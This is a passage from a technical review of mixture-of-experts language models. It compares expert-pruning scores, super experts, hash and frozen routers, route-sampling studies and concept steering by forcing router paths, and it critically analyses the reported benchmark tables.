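| Output length per token | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Summed router weight | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| Summed output length | 1,000 | 400 | 150 |
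| Average contribution | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Pruning by frequency or summed router weight would remove expert B, by summed output length C, and by average contribution A. Averaging keeps experts like B, which run rarely but have a strong effect when they do. But it can also remove the wrong expert, since A's contributions total 100 and C's total 60.

Lasby and colleagues derive their score from what happens when an expert disappears. The router selects the next-best expert i instead of the deleted expert j, and gives it a weight no larger than g_j. By the triangle inequality, the error from this substitution is at most

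g_j(x) · (‖E_j(x)‖ + ‖E_i(x)‖)

The replacement differs from token to token, so they minimise the part they can measure for each expert, g_j(x) · ‖E_j(x)‖. The bound ignores direction, so a redundant expert with large outputs gets a high score even when its replacement outputs almost the same vector and the real error is close to zero.

Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the error itself. For every set C of experts that a layer could keep, they compute

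error = ‖F(x) − F_C(x)‖

where F(x) is the layer's original output on the sample texts and F_C(x) its output with only the experts in C. They keep the set with the smallest error. In Mixtral there are 28 ways to remove two of eight experts and 70 ways to remove four, and the search takes about 30 or 90 minutes for the whole model. In a layer with 128 experts there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to remove half, so an exhaustive search is impossible.

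### Frequency against random removal

Lu and colleagues compared their method with removing experts by usage frequency or at random, using a sample of 128 passages of web text. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 34%.

| Method | Mixtral, 2 of 8 removed | Mixtral, 4 of 8 removed | Mixtral Instruct, 2 of 8 removed | Mixtral Instruct, 4 of 8 removed |
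|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 67.6 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Random | 63.0 | 56.4 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Frequency | 60.8 | 55.8 | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Smallest output error | 64.2 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 63.9 |

Removing the least used experts was worse than removing random ones in all four cases, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. The results of random removal vary from draw to draw, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but there is no sign that the counts helped. One likely reason is that Mixtral's router spreads tokens almost evenly over its experts, so their counts differ little.

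Minimising the output error scored 0.4 to 3.2 points higher on average than random removal. But random removal did better on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, in all four cases. A small error in one layer's output on web text evidently doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what is needed for exam questions.

### Removing half of the experts in larger models

Lasby and colleagues tested newer models with many more experts per layer. They removed 25% or 50% of the experts without further training. The next table gives their results at 50%. "Code" is the average of two program-writing tests, and "choice" is the average of the same eight multiple-choice tests that Lu and colleagues used.

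| Model (experts per layer) | Test | No removal | Frequency | Summed output length | Average contribution (REAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (128) | code | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| | choice | 72.1 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (128) | code | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| | choice | 74.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (160) | code | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
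| | choice | 75.0 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 (384) | code | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| | choice | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.7 | 64.3 |

On code, models score 9 to 61 points lower when their experts are chosen by frequency rather than by REAP. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 54.0% of the tasks with all its experts, 52.2% with half of them chosen by REAP, and none with half chosen by frequency.

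Pruning by usage frequency sometimes works about as well as REAP, though. With 25% of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B scored 55.3 on code when pruned by frequency, against 55.1 for REAP. Even with 50% removed, it scored 86.5 on mathematics when pruned by frequency, against 85.7 for REAP.

The comparison also doesn't show why REAP works. Unlike summed output length, REAP includes the router weight and averages over tokens instead of summing. Lasby and colleagues didn't test the summed router weight or the sum of weight times length, so the results can't separate the effects of these two differences. They also didn't test random removal, which would be a particularly useful comparison where frequency fails badly.

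### Multiple choice against generated text

The gap between frequency and REAP is much smaller on multiple choice, at 2 to 20 points. This is partly because multiple-choice scores cannot fall far below 34%, while a model that writes broken programs scores zero. On multiple choice, a damaged model also only has to give the right answer a higher probability than a few ready-made alternatives, whereas to write a program it has to get a long series of tokens right. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, only 37% of 1,000-token programs would be free of one.

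The kind of test can even reverse the ranking of methods. HC-SMoE merges similar experts into one instead of pruning them. When HC-SMoE and REAP each halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, HC-SMoE scored higher on multiple choice, with 54.2% against 50.3%. But it scored lower on code, with 36.4% against 54.1%, and on creative writing it scored 0.8, against 71.8 for REAP and 81.1 for the original model.

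Lasby and colleagues explain this by the loss of control over the mixture. Suppose the router gives experts i and j a combined weight of G, of which a share r goes to i. A merged expert replaces the varying share r with a fixed share α, which causes an error of length

G · |r − α| · ‖E_i(x) − E_j(x)‖

With G = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a share that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, the error on every token is a fifth of the difference between the two experts' outputs. The formula is approximate because it treats merging as a blend of the experts' outputs, whereas HC-SMoE averages their weights.

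Under REAP, however, Qwen3-30B's scores fell far more on multiple choice than on code, so generation is not always the more fragile ability. Lasby and colleagues used code as the sample text for these figures, which favours the code tests, but sampling web text instead improved the multiple-choice scores only slightly.

Even the lowest-scoring experts seem to contribute something. The full Qwen3-30B scored 81.4 on a coding test. Storing all its weights with 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the model to a quarter of its original size and gave a score of 80.5. Deleting half of the experts only halved the size and gave a lower score, 78.0.

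### The choice of sample text

All these scores depend on the text the model reads while researchers collect them. When Lu and colleagues used web text to choose two experts to remove from each layer, Mixtral's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell from 58.6% to 41.0%, while its average on the eight general tests fell by 3.4 points. When they repeated the search with mathematics problems, it selected the same experts in only four of Mixtral's 32 layers. Random selection would match in about one layer.

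Changing the sample text had a much larger effect on the models that Lasby and colleagues tested. When they chose the experts using web text, accuracy on code collapsed, and several of the pruned models scored zero because they no longer wrote coherent text.

The same thing can happen within a single exchange. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 12 most used of the 32 experts in gpt-oss-20b's last two layers. This did little damage on prompts, across texts on four topics, but much more on answers, whether gpt-oss-20b or another source had written them.

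The small loss on prompts is surprising because gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token. If it used all 32 equally, a token would have only a 1.4% chance of having all four of its experts among the 12. So while reading a prompt, the model must either use a few experts very heavily or hardly need the others. The test doesn't rule out using counts to choose experts, since counts taken on answers might have led to a better set of 12.

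Removal also changes how the model uses the experts that remain. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026), which argues for adjusting the router after compression, says that a token most often keeps some of its selected experts, rather than all or none. If researchers deleted a random quarter of 128 experts, a token that uses eight would keep all of them in a given layer only 9% of the time. Most tokens would then go partly to experts that the original router had ranked lower, and the original routing log doesn't record how those experts would process them.

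### Three experts out of 6,144

Pruning usually removes dozens of experts at once, but Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few experts whose removal alone is enough to break a model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these "super experts" among its 6,144 experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3.

The researchers found them by recording the largest value that each expert produced. An expert counts as a super expert if its peak is in the top 0.5% of peaks in the model and above a tenth of the highest one, and if the expert is in a layer where extreme values first build up in the hidden states. In Qwen3-30B, the three super experts have peaks of 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest peak is 63.5.

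They then skipped these experts whenever the router selected them, and compared the damage with that from skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts. The averages below cover nine tests for Qwen3-30B without step-by-step reasoning, and five for the models that reason before they answer.

| Model | Super experts | No removal | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
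| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Choosing the random experts from the same layers as the super experts made almost no difference. Without its super experts, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B repeated itself until it reached the length limit on nearly every mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts existing text, rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so it would not have reflected most of the damage.

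Super experts affect the whole text through its first token. The router gives them very high scores on this token, and they add very large values to its hidden state. In later layers, attention from the other tokens concentrates on the first token, making it what researchers call an attention sink. Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. The same super experts appeared on web text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, and in both the base models and the versions with further training.

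A count over all tokens can easily miss such a role. In a text of 2,048 tokens, an expert that ran only on the first token would run on 0.05% of them, while the average expert in Qwen3-30B runs on 6.25%. Pruning by frequency would remove that expert, but pruning by either score that includes output length would probably keep it.

However, Su and colleagues do not show that real super experts are used this rarely. The router scores were spread more evenly over the experts on tokens other than the first, so the super experts may process many of those tokens too. The pruning results for Qwen3-30B also suggest that super experts are used more often. The model still scored 87.1% on GSM8K after the less used half of its experts was deleted, but skipping its three super experts reduced its score from 89.6% to 42.4%. The two studies used somewhat different procedures, but pruning by frequency probably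 kept at least some of the super experts. If so, their usage counts would look normal, and counts would still be a poor measure of importance.

Pruning by usage frequency might have failed so completely on Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 because it removed super experts, which produce extreme outputs. Checking the deleted half of the experts for such outputs would test this.

### Choosing which experts to train

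Routing can also guide fine-tuning, which normally updates all of a model's parameters. In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek proposed expert-specialised fine-tuning, which uses the routing on a task's data to choose the experts to update and leaves the rest unchanged. Bai and colleagues introduced Router Lens in 2025 to find experts that help a model stay faithful to the text in its prompt. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (Guo, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) describes Router Lens as a way to choose experts for selective fine-tuning.

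Selective training can save at most about a third of the computation if the trained experts include some in the early layers. For a weight matrix W with input X and output Y = XW, training needs three multiplications of about the same size, which compute the output, the gradient for X, and the gradient for W. Leaving W unchanged saves only the last one, because earlier layers still need the gradient for X. The saving in memory can be much larger. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two running averages for every parameter it updates, in addition to the gradient. Updating only 5% of the experts removes 95% of this extra memory for expert parameters.

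If training the most used experts improved a model's performance on a task, that would be weak evidence that those experts contain the skill. An expert gets a gradient only from tokens that it processes, so ordinary fine-tuning also changes heavily used experts the most. Changing an expert that rarely runs on a task can hardly improve the model's performance on that task.

For the same reason, randomly chosen experts are too weak a control. Suppose the ten most used of 128 experts receive 60% of a task's selections. Ten random experts would receive about 8% on average, so training them would affect far less of the computation. A fairer control would be a different set of experts that also receives 60%. If training that set worked as well, the choice of experts would matter only because of how many tokens they process. Hase and colleagues' editing experiments are another reason for caution,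 since locating a fact in GPT-J hardly helped predict where an edit would work.

### What a successful score explains

REAP measures how much an expert adds to the hidden state, but not what it adds. An expert that closes brackets and one that supplies family words get the same score if their contributions are equally large. Engineers can therefore use the score to choose which experts to delete without learning what any of the experts do. Good accuracy after pruning is also ambiguous evidence about what the experts do, as good accuracy was for the converted T5, which kept most of its accuracy even with randomly grouped neurons.

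Pruning reveals more about what experts do when researchers compare different sample texts. Lasby and colleagues' pruned models could still program when the researchers used code to choose which experts to keep, but largely lost this ability when they used web text. Removing experts is an intervention, and the result fits the idea that some experts matter more for code than for ordinary prose.

But the code samples were also formatted as conversations with instructions and answers, and the web text was not. The pruned models could not write coherent text, which suggests that they lost something broader than programming ability, perhaps experts needed for answering in a conversation. Researchers could separate the effects of subject and format by using conversations about code to choose one set of experts and conversations about another subject, such as history, to choose a second, then testing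 both sets on both subjects. If each set did better on its own subject, format could not explain the difference.

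## Does it matter which expert a token is sent to?

Pruning shows which experts a model can do without. Other experiments keep all the experts and change which tokens each one receives. If a model with arbitrary routes predicts text as well as one with a learned router, good performance is not evidence that learned routing divides the work among experts in a meaningful way.

### Assigning tokens by lookup table

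Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a table that they filled in before training. The table sends every occurrence of a token to the same expert:

y = E_hash(t)(x)

Here t is the token and x is its hidden state. The expert processes x, which includes context, but context does not affect which expert is chosen. The method needs no router weights and no load-balancing loss.

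The researchers trained transformers on Reddit discussions with one MoE layer of 64 experts. The validation perplexity was 23.16 with the table and 23.65 with the learned router of a Switch Transformer, which also runs one expert per token. A dense model with the same computation per token reached 24.90. The table's advantage grew slightly with 128 experts and disappeared with 16. With five MoE layers of 16 experts each, the learned router had the lower perplexity, at 23.00 against 23.21 for the table. The learned router also did better on Wikipedia articles split into a vocabulary of 268,000 tokens, but not when the vocabulary had 8,000.

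Roller and colleagues also tried different ways of filling in the table, each with 64 experts.

| How the table chooses the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense model, no experts | 24.90 |
| By token, arbitrary but with balanced traffic | 23.16 |
| By token, at random | 23.22 |
| By token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| By token, similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
| By the previous token | 24.16 |
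| By position in the text | 25.07 |
| By the next token, which the model has to predict | 1.97 |

Routing by position did no better than the dense model, despite the extra parameters. So the assignment has to depend on something relevant to the prediction, and the current token is enough. Sending similar tokens to the same expert worked less well than spreading them across experts at random. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, which are easier to make with separate weights. If so, an expert with a coherent vocabulary isn't necessarily a sign that tokens are divided well among the experts.

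The last row tests what routing could achieve if the model knew the next token in advance, which no real model does. A route chosen with this knowledge can look extremely good because the choice among 64 experts can itself convey up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about the token. The dense model's perplexity corresponds to about 4.6 bits of uncertainty per token, and routing by the answer reduced this to about 1 bit.

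### Why experts specialise under a random table

A fixed table sends each expert the same tokens from the first training step to the last. If the table assigns "daughter", "seven" and the semicolon to one expert, that expert learns to process all three, and no other expert in that layer is trained on them.

Roller and colleagues think that fixing which tokens go to each expert may even help, because experts can start to specialise at once. With a learned router, experts have to learn while the set of tokens they receive keeps changing. In models with 4.5 billion parameters, the fixed table beat BASE Layers, a method that learns to assign an equal number of tokens to each expert. BASE became mildly unstable late in training, which the researchers tentatively attribute to shifting assignments.

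This is a problem for some of the evidence about trained MoEs. On OLMoE's measure of vocabulary specialisation, every token in a table-routed model would score 100%, because all its occurrences go to one expert. Removing an expert would probably harm the tokens assigned to it much more than other tokens. The expert would then appear specialised in both a counting test and an ablation test, even though its tokens were grouped at random.

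### Drawing experts at random

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* that learned routing did not work better than random routing for machine translation. They compared versions of the Switch Transformer that routed by token, by sentence or at random, and all three translated German and Vietnamese into English about equally well.

However, a dense transformer of the same size did about as well. Since the experts brought no clear benefit, the test couldn't show whether learned routing contributes to one. Each layer also had only two experts, which leaves a router little to choose from.

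The researchers then built a model, THOR, that draws its experts at random both in training and in use. In each training step it draws a pair of experts per layer, makes one prediction with the first expert of each pair (p₁) and another with the second (p₂), and minimises

loss = CE(p₁) + CE(p₂) + α · ½ [KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)]

CE is the ordinary prediction error, and the KL terms measure how much the two predictions differ. The last part of the loss therefore pushes the experts to agree, which works against specialisation. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, THOR scored 34.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the Switch Transformer scored 31.7. Dense models with two other methods of stabilising predictions scored 32.5 and 32.2, so part of THOR's gain probably comes from the agreement term rather than from random routing.

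### Routers frozen at their initial values

Routing with fixed random weights is less arbitrary than choosing an expert at random for each input. The router still scores hidden states, so it tends to send similar ones to the same expert, and the rest of the network can adapt to this division during training.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, used frozen routers to study how experts change the work that attention does. Their main task, add-7, is ordinary addition with carries. The model reads a three-digit number, ones digit first, and writes the four digits of that number plus 7. For 593 it reads 3, 9, 5 and should write 0, 0, 6, 0, which is 600 in reverse. (A separate task used modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at 113.)

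The models were tiny, with one transformer layer and hidden states of 64 entries. The dense feed-forward network had 256 neurons and the MoE had four experts of 64 neurons each, so both had about 33,000 feed-forward parameters. The MoE ran one expert per token. All versions solved the task perfectly. The researchers then set the feed-forward output to zero and measured the share of digits that were still correct, averaged over five training runs.

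| Model | Neurons per token | Correct digits without the feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 11.9% |
| Narrow dense | 64 | 23.7% |
| MoE, learned router | 64 | 44.3% |
| MoE, frozen random router | 64 | 49.1% |

The increase from 11.9% to 23.7% comes from giving each token fewer neurons, and the further increase to 44.3% from splitting the network into experts. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that attention takes over work from the feed-forward part when that part is restricted in these ways, and that learned routing adds no effect they could detect. But with only five runs per model, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two routers extends about 16 points either way.

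The 44.3% should also be compared with a baseline of 32.3%. The fourth digit is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 possible inputs, so always writing 0 there and guessing the other three digits would give (99.3 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 32.3%. After the ablation, both dense models score below this baseline, and the MoE scores only 12 points above it. The accuracy at each position is better evidence, because the MoE's attention got 38% to 56% of the digits right, including at the three positions where guessing gives 10%.

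Learned routers produced specialised experts in some runs. Removing the expert that received most of the "+7" digits lowered accuracy by an average of 31 points on those digits but only 7 points on digits that needed a carry. However, how much the experts specialised varied greatly between runs, and a model with a frozen router solved add-7 just as well, so specialisation was not necessary for this task.

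Learning the router had a larger effect on training speed. On modular addition, all five models with learned routers reached 99% accuracy on new examples, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. Four of the five models with frozen routers also reached it, but took a median of about 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still at chance after 40,000. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that their figures carry over to large language models, where work can also move between layers.

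### Similar quality from different routers

Learned routers can also differ greatly in design. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained language models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 1,024 single-neuron experts. For each token, the router reduced the hidden state to 64 numbers and selected the 12 experts whose learned vectors were closest to it in direction.

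The researchers varied how a token moves through the experts. One version selected 12 experts at once, while another selected four in each of three rounds and updated the hidden state after each round. Across five versions with three training runs each, perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72. All ten pairs of versions passed a test of statistical equivalence, which checks whether two results differ by less than a margin chosen in advance, here about one point of perplexity.

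Although the versions were equivalent within this margin, the averages of the best and worst differed by 0.60 points, five times the typical variation between runs of the same version. The ordinary linear router was outside the group, with a perplexity of 32.76. It had 5.3 times as many routing parameters, and giving the other type of router the same number closed two thirds of the gap.

Part of the explanation is that the versions differed less than their designs suggest. In the version with repeated selection, the second update pointed in nearly the same direction as the first (cosine similarity of 0.81), so repeating the selection mostly made the same update larger. A single learned scaling factor had the same effect.

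Ternovtsii and Bilak also tried two arbitrary routers, in one run each. Frozen random expert vectors gave a perplexity of 35.03 and a table based on position gave 36.04, which they describe as a graceful loss. But a dense model with only 12 neurons per layer, which uses the same computation per token, reached 34.49. Both arbitrary routers were therefore worse than having no extra experts, and the best of the five learned versions beat the dense model by only about half a point. As in the translation experiment, adding experts brought little benefit, so there was little for routing to explain.

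### Would another route have been better?

Comparing whole models can't show whether a trained router makes good choices for individual tokens. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B and three other MoEs without changing any weights:

1. Let the model solve difficult competition-style mathematics problems, and keep one correct solution for each.
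2. At one layer, take the 32 experts with the highest router scores for a token. Add random noise to the scores and select the top eight, as the model normally would. Repeat this to get 32 alternative routes with the same amount of computation.
3. Run the rest of the model with each route, and record the probability it gives to the token that came next in the correct solution.

They sorted tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B's last layer.

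| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50% to 90%) | Fragile (up to 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's own route is the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token, own route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the next token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

For most tokens, the choice of route made almost no difference. For fragile tokens, at least one alternative matched or beat the router's route 99% of the time, and the best alternative raised the probability by 20.4 points on average. This gain was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and the middle layer (12.8 points). In the last layers of the other three models, it ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

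These gaps overstate how badly the router chooses, because the comparison picks the best route after the next token is known. Suppose the 32 alternatives varied at random around 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of them would average about 61%, even if the hidden state held no information about which one it would be. Some fragile tokens may also be free choices of wording, such as "so" or "therefore". Whether a route that favours "so" looks best or worst then depends on which word the solution happened to use. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the token in the solution was sampled by luck.

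Ranking the routes also gives a milder picture. On fragile tokens, the router's route was the best of the 33 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a route picked at random. It was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick. One would expect this from a typical route that is seldom extremely good or bad.

### Retraining only the last router

A router can learn to choose better routes only if the hidden state indicates which routes are better. To test whether it does, Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B's last router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. When a sampled route gave a lower error than the current one on a hard token, training raised the scores of the experts used only by the better route and lowered the scores of the experts used only by the current route. They did the same with gpt-oss-20b.

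They then tested both models on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and measured how often at least one of K attempts was correct. The retrained models did slightly better for most values of K, and the 95% confidence bands did not overlap for some of them. Yoon and colleagues present this as a sign that better routing is possible, not as a practical method.

It is less clear that the improvement came from better routes on fragile tokens. On solutions that the original model had written, the route chosen by Qwen3-30B's new router was the best of 33 for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the next token in this group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Some tokens also changed groups, because the alternative routes come from the new router too. Over all tokens, weighting the groups by size, the average probability rose by only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage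 points. A useful control would be to train the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary prediction error, which would show whether comparing routes adds anything beyond extra training on mathematics.

### The loss scores only the route taken

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to how routers learn. Let C be the prediction error for a token, S the set of selected experts, g_j the weight of expert j, and y the layer's output. If the weights of the selected experts sum to one, the error changes with the router score s_j as follows:

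∂C/∂s_j = g_j · ∇_y C · (E_j(x) − y) if j is in S, and 0 otherwise

For a selected expert, the formula compares its output with the layer's combined output. If moving the combined output towards the expert's output would reduce the error, training raises the expert's score. For an expert that did not run, E_j(x) is not computed, so training has no information about whether that expert would have done better.

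In models that don't rescale the weights after selection, an unselected expert's score does receive a gradient, because it affects the softmax, but the gradient still doesn't contain that expert's output. The load-balancing loss can make a router try neglected experts more often, but it depends only on router probabilities and token counts, not on how well an expert would have processed a particular token.

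Training never compares a token's usual experts with the others, which could help explain why the broad routing pattern appeared early in both OpenMoE and OLMoE. It may also be part of the reason learned routers did not clearly beat Roller and colleagues' random tables.

### What the theory of task routing proves

Experts could still specialise in meaningful ways. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can have a separate expert for each task.

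In their model, a task consists of sentence templates and a list of facts. One task might combine the template "_ is in _" with the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain. If a task has T templates of at most L words and fewer than N facts, an expert with at most

L · T + N

neurons is enough for it. With five templates of up to 12 words and a limit of 200 facts, that is 12 × 5 + 200 = 260 neurons, regardless of how many other tasks the model knows. The theorem states that weights exist for which the router sends every sentence to its task's expert and the model gives nearly all its probability to valid next words.

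The proof constructs these weights directly. One attention head extracts the template and the current position in it, and another extracts the subject, such as "Paris". The router uses only the first head's output. The selected expert then either continues the template or looks up the fact.

The construction also seems to require that the words so far identify the task, and one of the paper's own examples doesn't meet this condition. "Paris is" could continue with "in France" and "English is" with "spoken widely in Canada", which belong to different tasks. Without the subject, only "is" remains in both cases, so a router that ignores the subject can't yet tell the tasks apart.

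The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find such weights, and the paper's experiments suggest that it usually doesn't. Nandakumar and colleagues trained a one-layer MoE on templates and facts from Wikidata, a public database. When they trained it on prediction error alone, or added a load-balancing loss, each task spread over many experts. Tasks and experts matched clearly only when they added a loss that trained the router to send each task to its assigned expert. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so the model could learn the facts equally well without dividing them by task.

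### Three questions with separate answers

Language models trained in 2021 with a fixed table that assigns each token to an expert did roughly as well as those trained with a learned router, at sizes up to 4.5 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about current models, which run several experts per token in nearly every layer. The table did worse relative to the learned router when Roller and colleagues used five MoE layers instead of one.

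Whether a trained model tolerates a changed route depends on its final weights. A table-routed model could have learned with almost any random table, but swapping two experts' entries after training would send each one tokens it had never processed, and predictions would probably get worse. In Qwen3-30B, about 79% of tokens in the correct solutions kept an average probability above 90% under alternative routes. But the researchers changed the route of only one token in one layer at a time and drew the alternatives from experts the router ranked highly, so the model may be much less tolerant of larger changes.

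Some individual experts do matter in a trained model. In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), blocking one expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on prompts that called for them. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about 1% of experts run on a given token, so the random one was probably not in use. Blocking the expert chosen for number words also had no effect, since it rarely ran on the test prompts. The same models had reached similar quality with quite different routers, so experts in a trained model can have specific roles even if another division of work would have served equally well.

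It is still unclear whether the chosen route is the best one. When learned and arbitrary routes perform equally well, the choice may hardly matter, or the learned router may choose poorly. Roller and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation and suggested that perhaps no method of the time routed particularly well. Yoon and colleagues propose training routers from the start on the errors of several sampled routes. If such a router clearly beat both an ordinary learned router and a random routing table with the same training compute, the choice of expert would matter more than it appears to from the comparisons so far.

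## Does forcing a token onto other experts change what the model does?

Yoon and colleagues changed the route of one token in one layer and measured whether the prediction got better or worse. A stronger test of what experts do is to force a token onto experts associated with a known concept, in many layers at once, and check whether the output changes in the expected direction. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (*What MoE Routing Controls*, 2026) ran this test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and runs eight of 128 experts in each.

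They started from Ye and colleagues' finding that tokens with the same path through the experts often have related meanings. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a few tokens that clearly express a concept, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion.
2. Run them through the model and record each token's top-scoring expert in every layer.
3. In each layer, take the expert that came top most often. These experts form the target path.
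4. While the model writes, add a constant (usually 8) to the target expert's router score in each steered layer, usually layers 16 to 31.

The target expert then joins the selected set, and the router still chooses the other seven. The researchers don't edit the hidden state, so any change in the output must come from which experts run and how much weight each gets. As a control, they add the same constant to one randomly chosen expert per layer.

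### From type annotations to strings of digits

Athmaram and colleagues tested the colons whose paths Ye and colleagues had traced. They forced those in Python type annotations, such as "total: float", onto the path that colons in clock times take in layers 8 to 39, then let the model continue. The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792. With a random path, the share was 0.018.

They describe this as a 44-fold increase over the random path, but it is a ninefold increase over the unmodified model. The continuations they print are strings such as "188108824081" and "843.01 in,002", which are not times of day. The path clearly makes the model write numbers, but "clock time" is too narrow a label for its effect.

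Part of the effect comes from the digits already written. When the researchers forced the path on only the first four of 12 generated tokens, the digit share was still 0.60. If that share is counted by token, about 40% of the other eight tokens must have been digits even if all of the first four were, and the model chose its own experts for those eight.

### A push towards religious words

For topics, the researchers built the path from Chinese words and measured English ones, so that the path couldn't raise the score just by making the model repeat the tokens used to build it. They used 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". On the religion path, English religious words were 7.1 times as likely as on a random path. Words on a second list, which wasn't used to build the path, were 12.4 times as likely. The religion path also had a larger effect than any of 30 additional random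 paths.

The text the model wrote hardly changed, though. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that topic words don't reinforce themselves as digits do, but they tested self-reinforcement only with digits. A simpler explanation is that the probabilities stayed low. The total probability of religious words rose from 0.0012 to 0.0083. If the model sampled every token at these rates, a 20-token continuation would have a 15% chance of containing a religious word, up from 2%. If it always wrote the most likely token, it would probably write none. On the clock-time path, the probability of clock-time tokens reached 0.457, so a first digit was much more likely to appear.

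The rise in religious words is also less specific than the random control suggests. In a test that forced each concept's path and measured every concept's words, the religion path multiplied the odds of religious words by about 13. The nature path multiplied them by about 5 and made nature words less likely. Another concept's path is therefore a stricter control than a random path, and the religion path raised the odds of religious words about 2.5 times as much as the nature path did.

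### The expert or its weight?

Adding 8 to a router score does more than select an expert. Through the softmax, it multiplies the expert's share by e⁸, or about 2,981, before rescaling. Suppose the target expert would normally get 1% of the selected experts' total weight. With the constant it gets

0.01 × 2,981 / (0.01 × 2,981 + 0.99) ≈ 0.97

and the other seven experts share the remaining 3%. In Qwen3-30B, an expert that comes top naturally has a weight of about 0.42, while a forced expert has about 0.96. Forcing therefore almost switches off the experts that the router chose.

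This extra weight matters, because raising the constant from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457, even though the target expert already ranked first in every steered layer with a constant of 6.

Athmaram and colleagues set the expert's weight directly to separate its effect from that of the expert itself. They also replaced the religion experts with others that run equally often or have equally long outputs. The table shows how many times as likely religious words became, with 95% intervals where available.

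| Religion path | Compared with | Main word list | Held-out word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.42 | unmodified model | 3.45 (1.44 to 9.82) | 2.91 (0.76 to 5.52) |
| Weight 0.125 | unmodified model | 0.95 (0.49 to 1.81) | not given |
| Full constant | experts that run equally often | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Full constant | experts with equally long outputs | 6.6 | 1.5 |

The choice of expert matters. A random expert did not raise religious words above their normal level at any weight, and the matched experts did not reproduce the effect. But the religion experts also had no effect at a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. The model rescales the weights afterwards, so the experts received about 0.27 in that test and 0.55 in the test at 0.42. Forcing shows what these experts do when they dominate their layers, which may differ from what they do as one of eight.

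### Concepts and models that did not respond

Only two of nine concepts, religion and money, responded strongly to forcing. Law responded weakly, and not on its held-out words. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Neither the rarity nor the distinctiveness of a concept's words predicted how well it could be steered. Steering also didn't require a concept's words to route consistently, since words about money had the same top expert only 48% of the time. For religion, forcing eight layers at a time worked only in the middle of the network.

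The effect on religious words was much weaker in two of the three other models.

| Model | Concepts with their own path | Religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

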